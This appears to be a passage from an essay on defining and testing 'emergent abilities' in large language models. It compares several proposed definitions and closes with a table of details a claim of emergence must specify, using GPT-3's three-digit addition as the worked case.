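O'Brien and colleagues define emergence as a property of a model family, task, metric and prompt together. Including the prompt is sensible because it can affect whether an ability appears. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes how Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks. Without solved examples in the prompt, they found emergent abilities on only two tasks, one about Hindu knowledge and one about the grammar of nonsense words. But these four items aren't enough to determine whether an ability is emergent, because the test that O'Brien and colleagues use also needs a set of model sizes, a type of curve and a margin of error.

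*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* argues that earlier studies don't define emergence precisely and that researchers need to agree on what evidence is sufficient. Current usage arguably treats an abrupt curve as necessary, but the review questions whether it is enough, and whether researchers should simply adopt the physicist's concept of a phase transition. Learning from examples in the prompt may not be a phase transition in the technical sense, but it clearly gives larger models different abilities. The review favors a definition that helps to identify which new abilities are predictable. That would be useful, but if "emergent" already means "unpredictable", the definition may assume what it is meant to help find out.

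Lubana and colleagues propose three conditions for emergence. Performance on a task must improve nonlinearly, several tasks must improve this way at the same time, and the model must be learning a structure in the data that explains the improvement. Requiring several tasks makes the result less likely to depend on one badly chosen metric. However, whether improvement counts as nonlinear depends on the axis, and the researchers deliberately leave "structure" informal, so two people could apply the definition to the same model and disagree.

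In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that neither surprise nor an abrupt curve makes an ability emergent. They give the example of a program that works only once the programmer adds its last control loop. Its performance jumps at that point, but nobody would call that emergence. They would reserve the word for cases where a few internal variables are enough to explain or predict the behaviour without looking at individual weights. Engineers can similarly predict how a fluid flows from bulk properties such as pressure, without tracking its molecules.

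They also list the assumptions behind the usual claims of emergence. The ability must be new and general, not the result of memorized answers or other shortcuts. Simpler models must lack it, and it must be unexpected given the training data and the models' size. They say nobody has conclusively verified any of these assumptions. This seems too severe for three-digit addition, at least regarding memorization and the smaller models' failure, because Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the test problems and tested seven smaller models. Nobody can verify that the ability was unexpected until someone specifies the method for predicting it.

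The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* adopts their approach and says that without evidence of an internal mechanism, emergence "collapses into observer-side surprise". This overlooks the difference between surprise and measurement, because Ann's failed forecast and the jump in GPT-3's scores are repeatable results whatever is happening inside the model. Requiring a mechanism would also leave most cases undecided, since according to the survey, researchers haven't tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list for a mechanism. The requirement would still need a margin of error, because someone has to decide how accurately the internal variables must predict the behaviour.

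### What a claim of emergence must state

*From Approximation to Emergence* treats emergence as a statement about a sequence of models and a specified observable, and as a hypothesis to test rather than an explanation. For others to test a claim of emergence, it must specify more than the models and the observable. The table gives the additional details for GPT-3's addition, using Ann's forecast.

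| What to state | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Model family and training | GPT-3, with 300 billion tokens for every model |
| Sizes and runs | Eight sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with one model each |
| Task and prompt | 2,000 problems, with 50 solved examples in the prompt |
| Metric | Exact match |
| Measure of scale | Number of parameters, on a logarithmic axis |
| Sharpness: measure, result and cutoff | Breakthroughness of 321, with a cutoff of 100 |
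| Unpredictability: target | The score at 175 billion parameters |
| Data | The scores at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters |
| Method | A straight line through both scores |
| Largest acceptable error | 20 percentage points |
| Distance | A factor of 13 in parameters |
| Forecast and actual score | 38% and 80.4% |
| When the forecaster chose the method | After the result was public |

Someone who claims only that the ability appears sharply can leave out the target and every item below it, but someone who claims that it is unpredictable needs every item except the sharpness measure. Once the details are filled in, Ann can correctly say that a straight line fails to predict GPT-3's addition score, and Ben can correctly say that a logistic curve predicts it.
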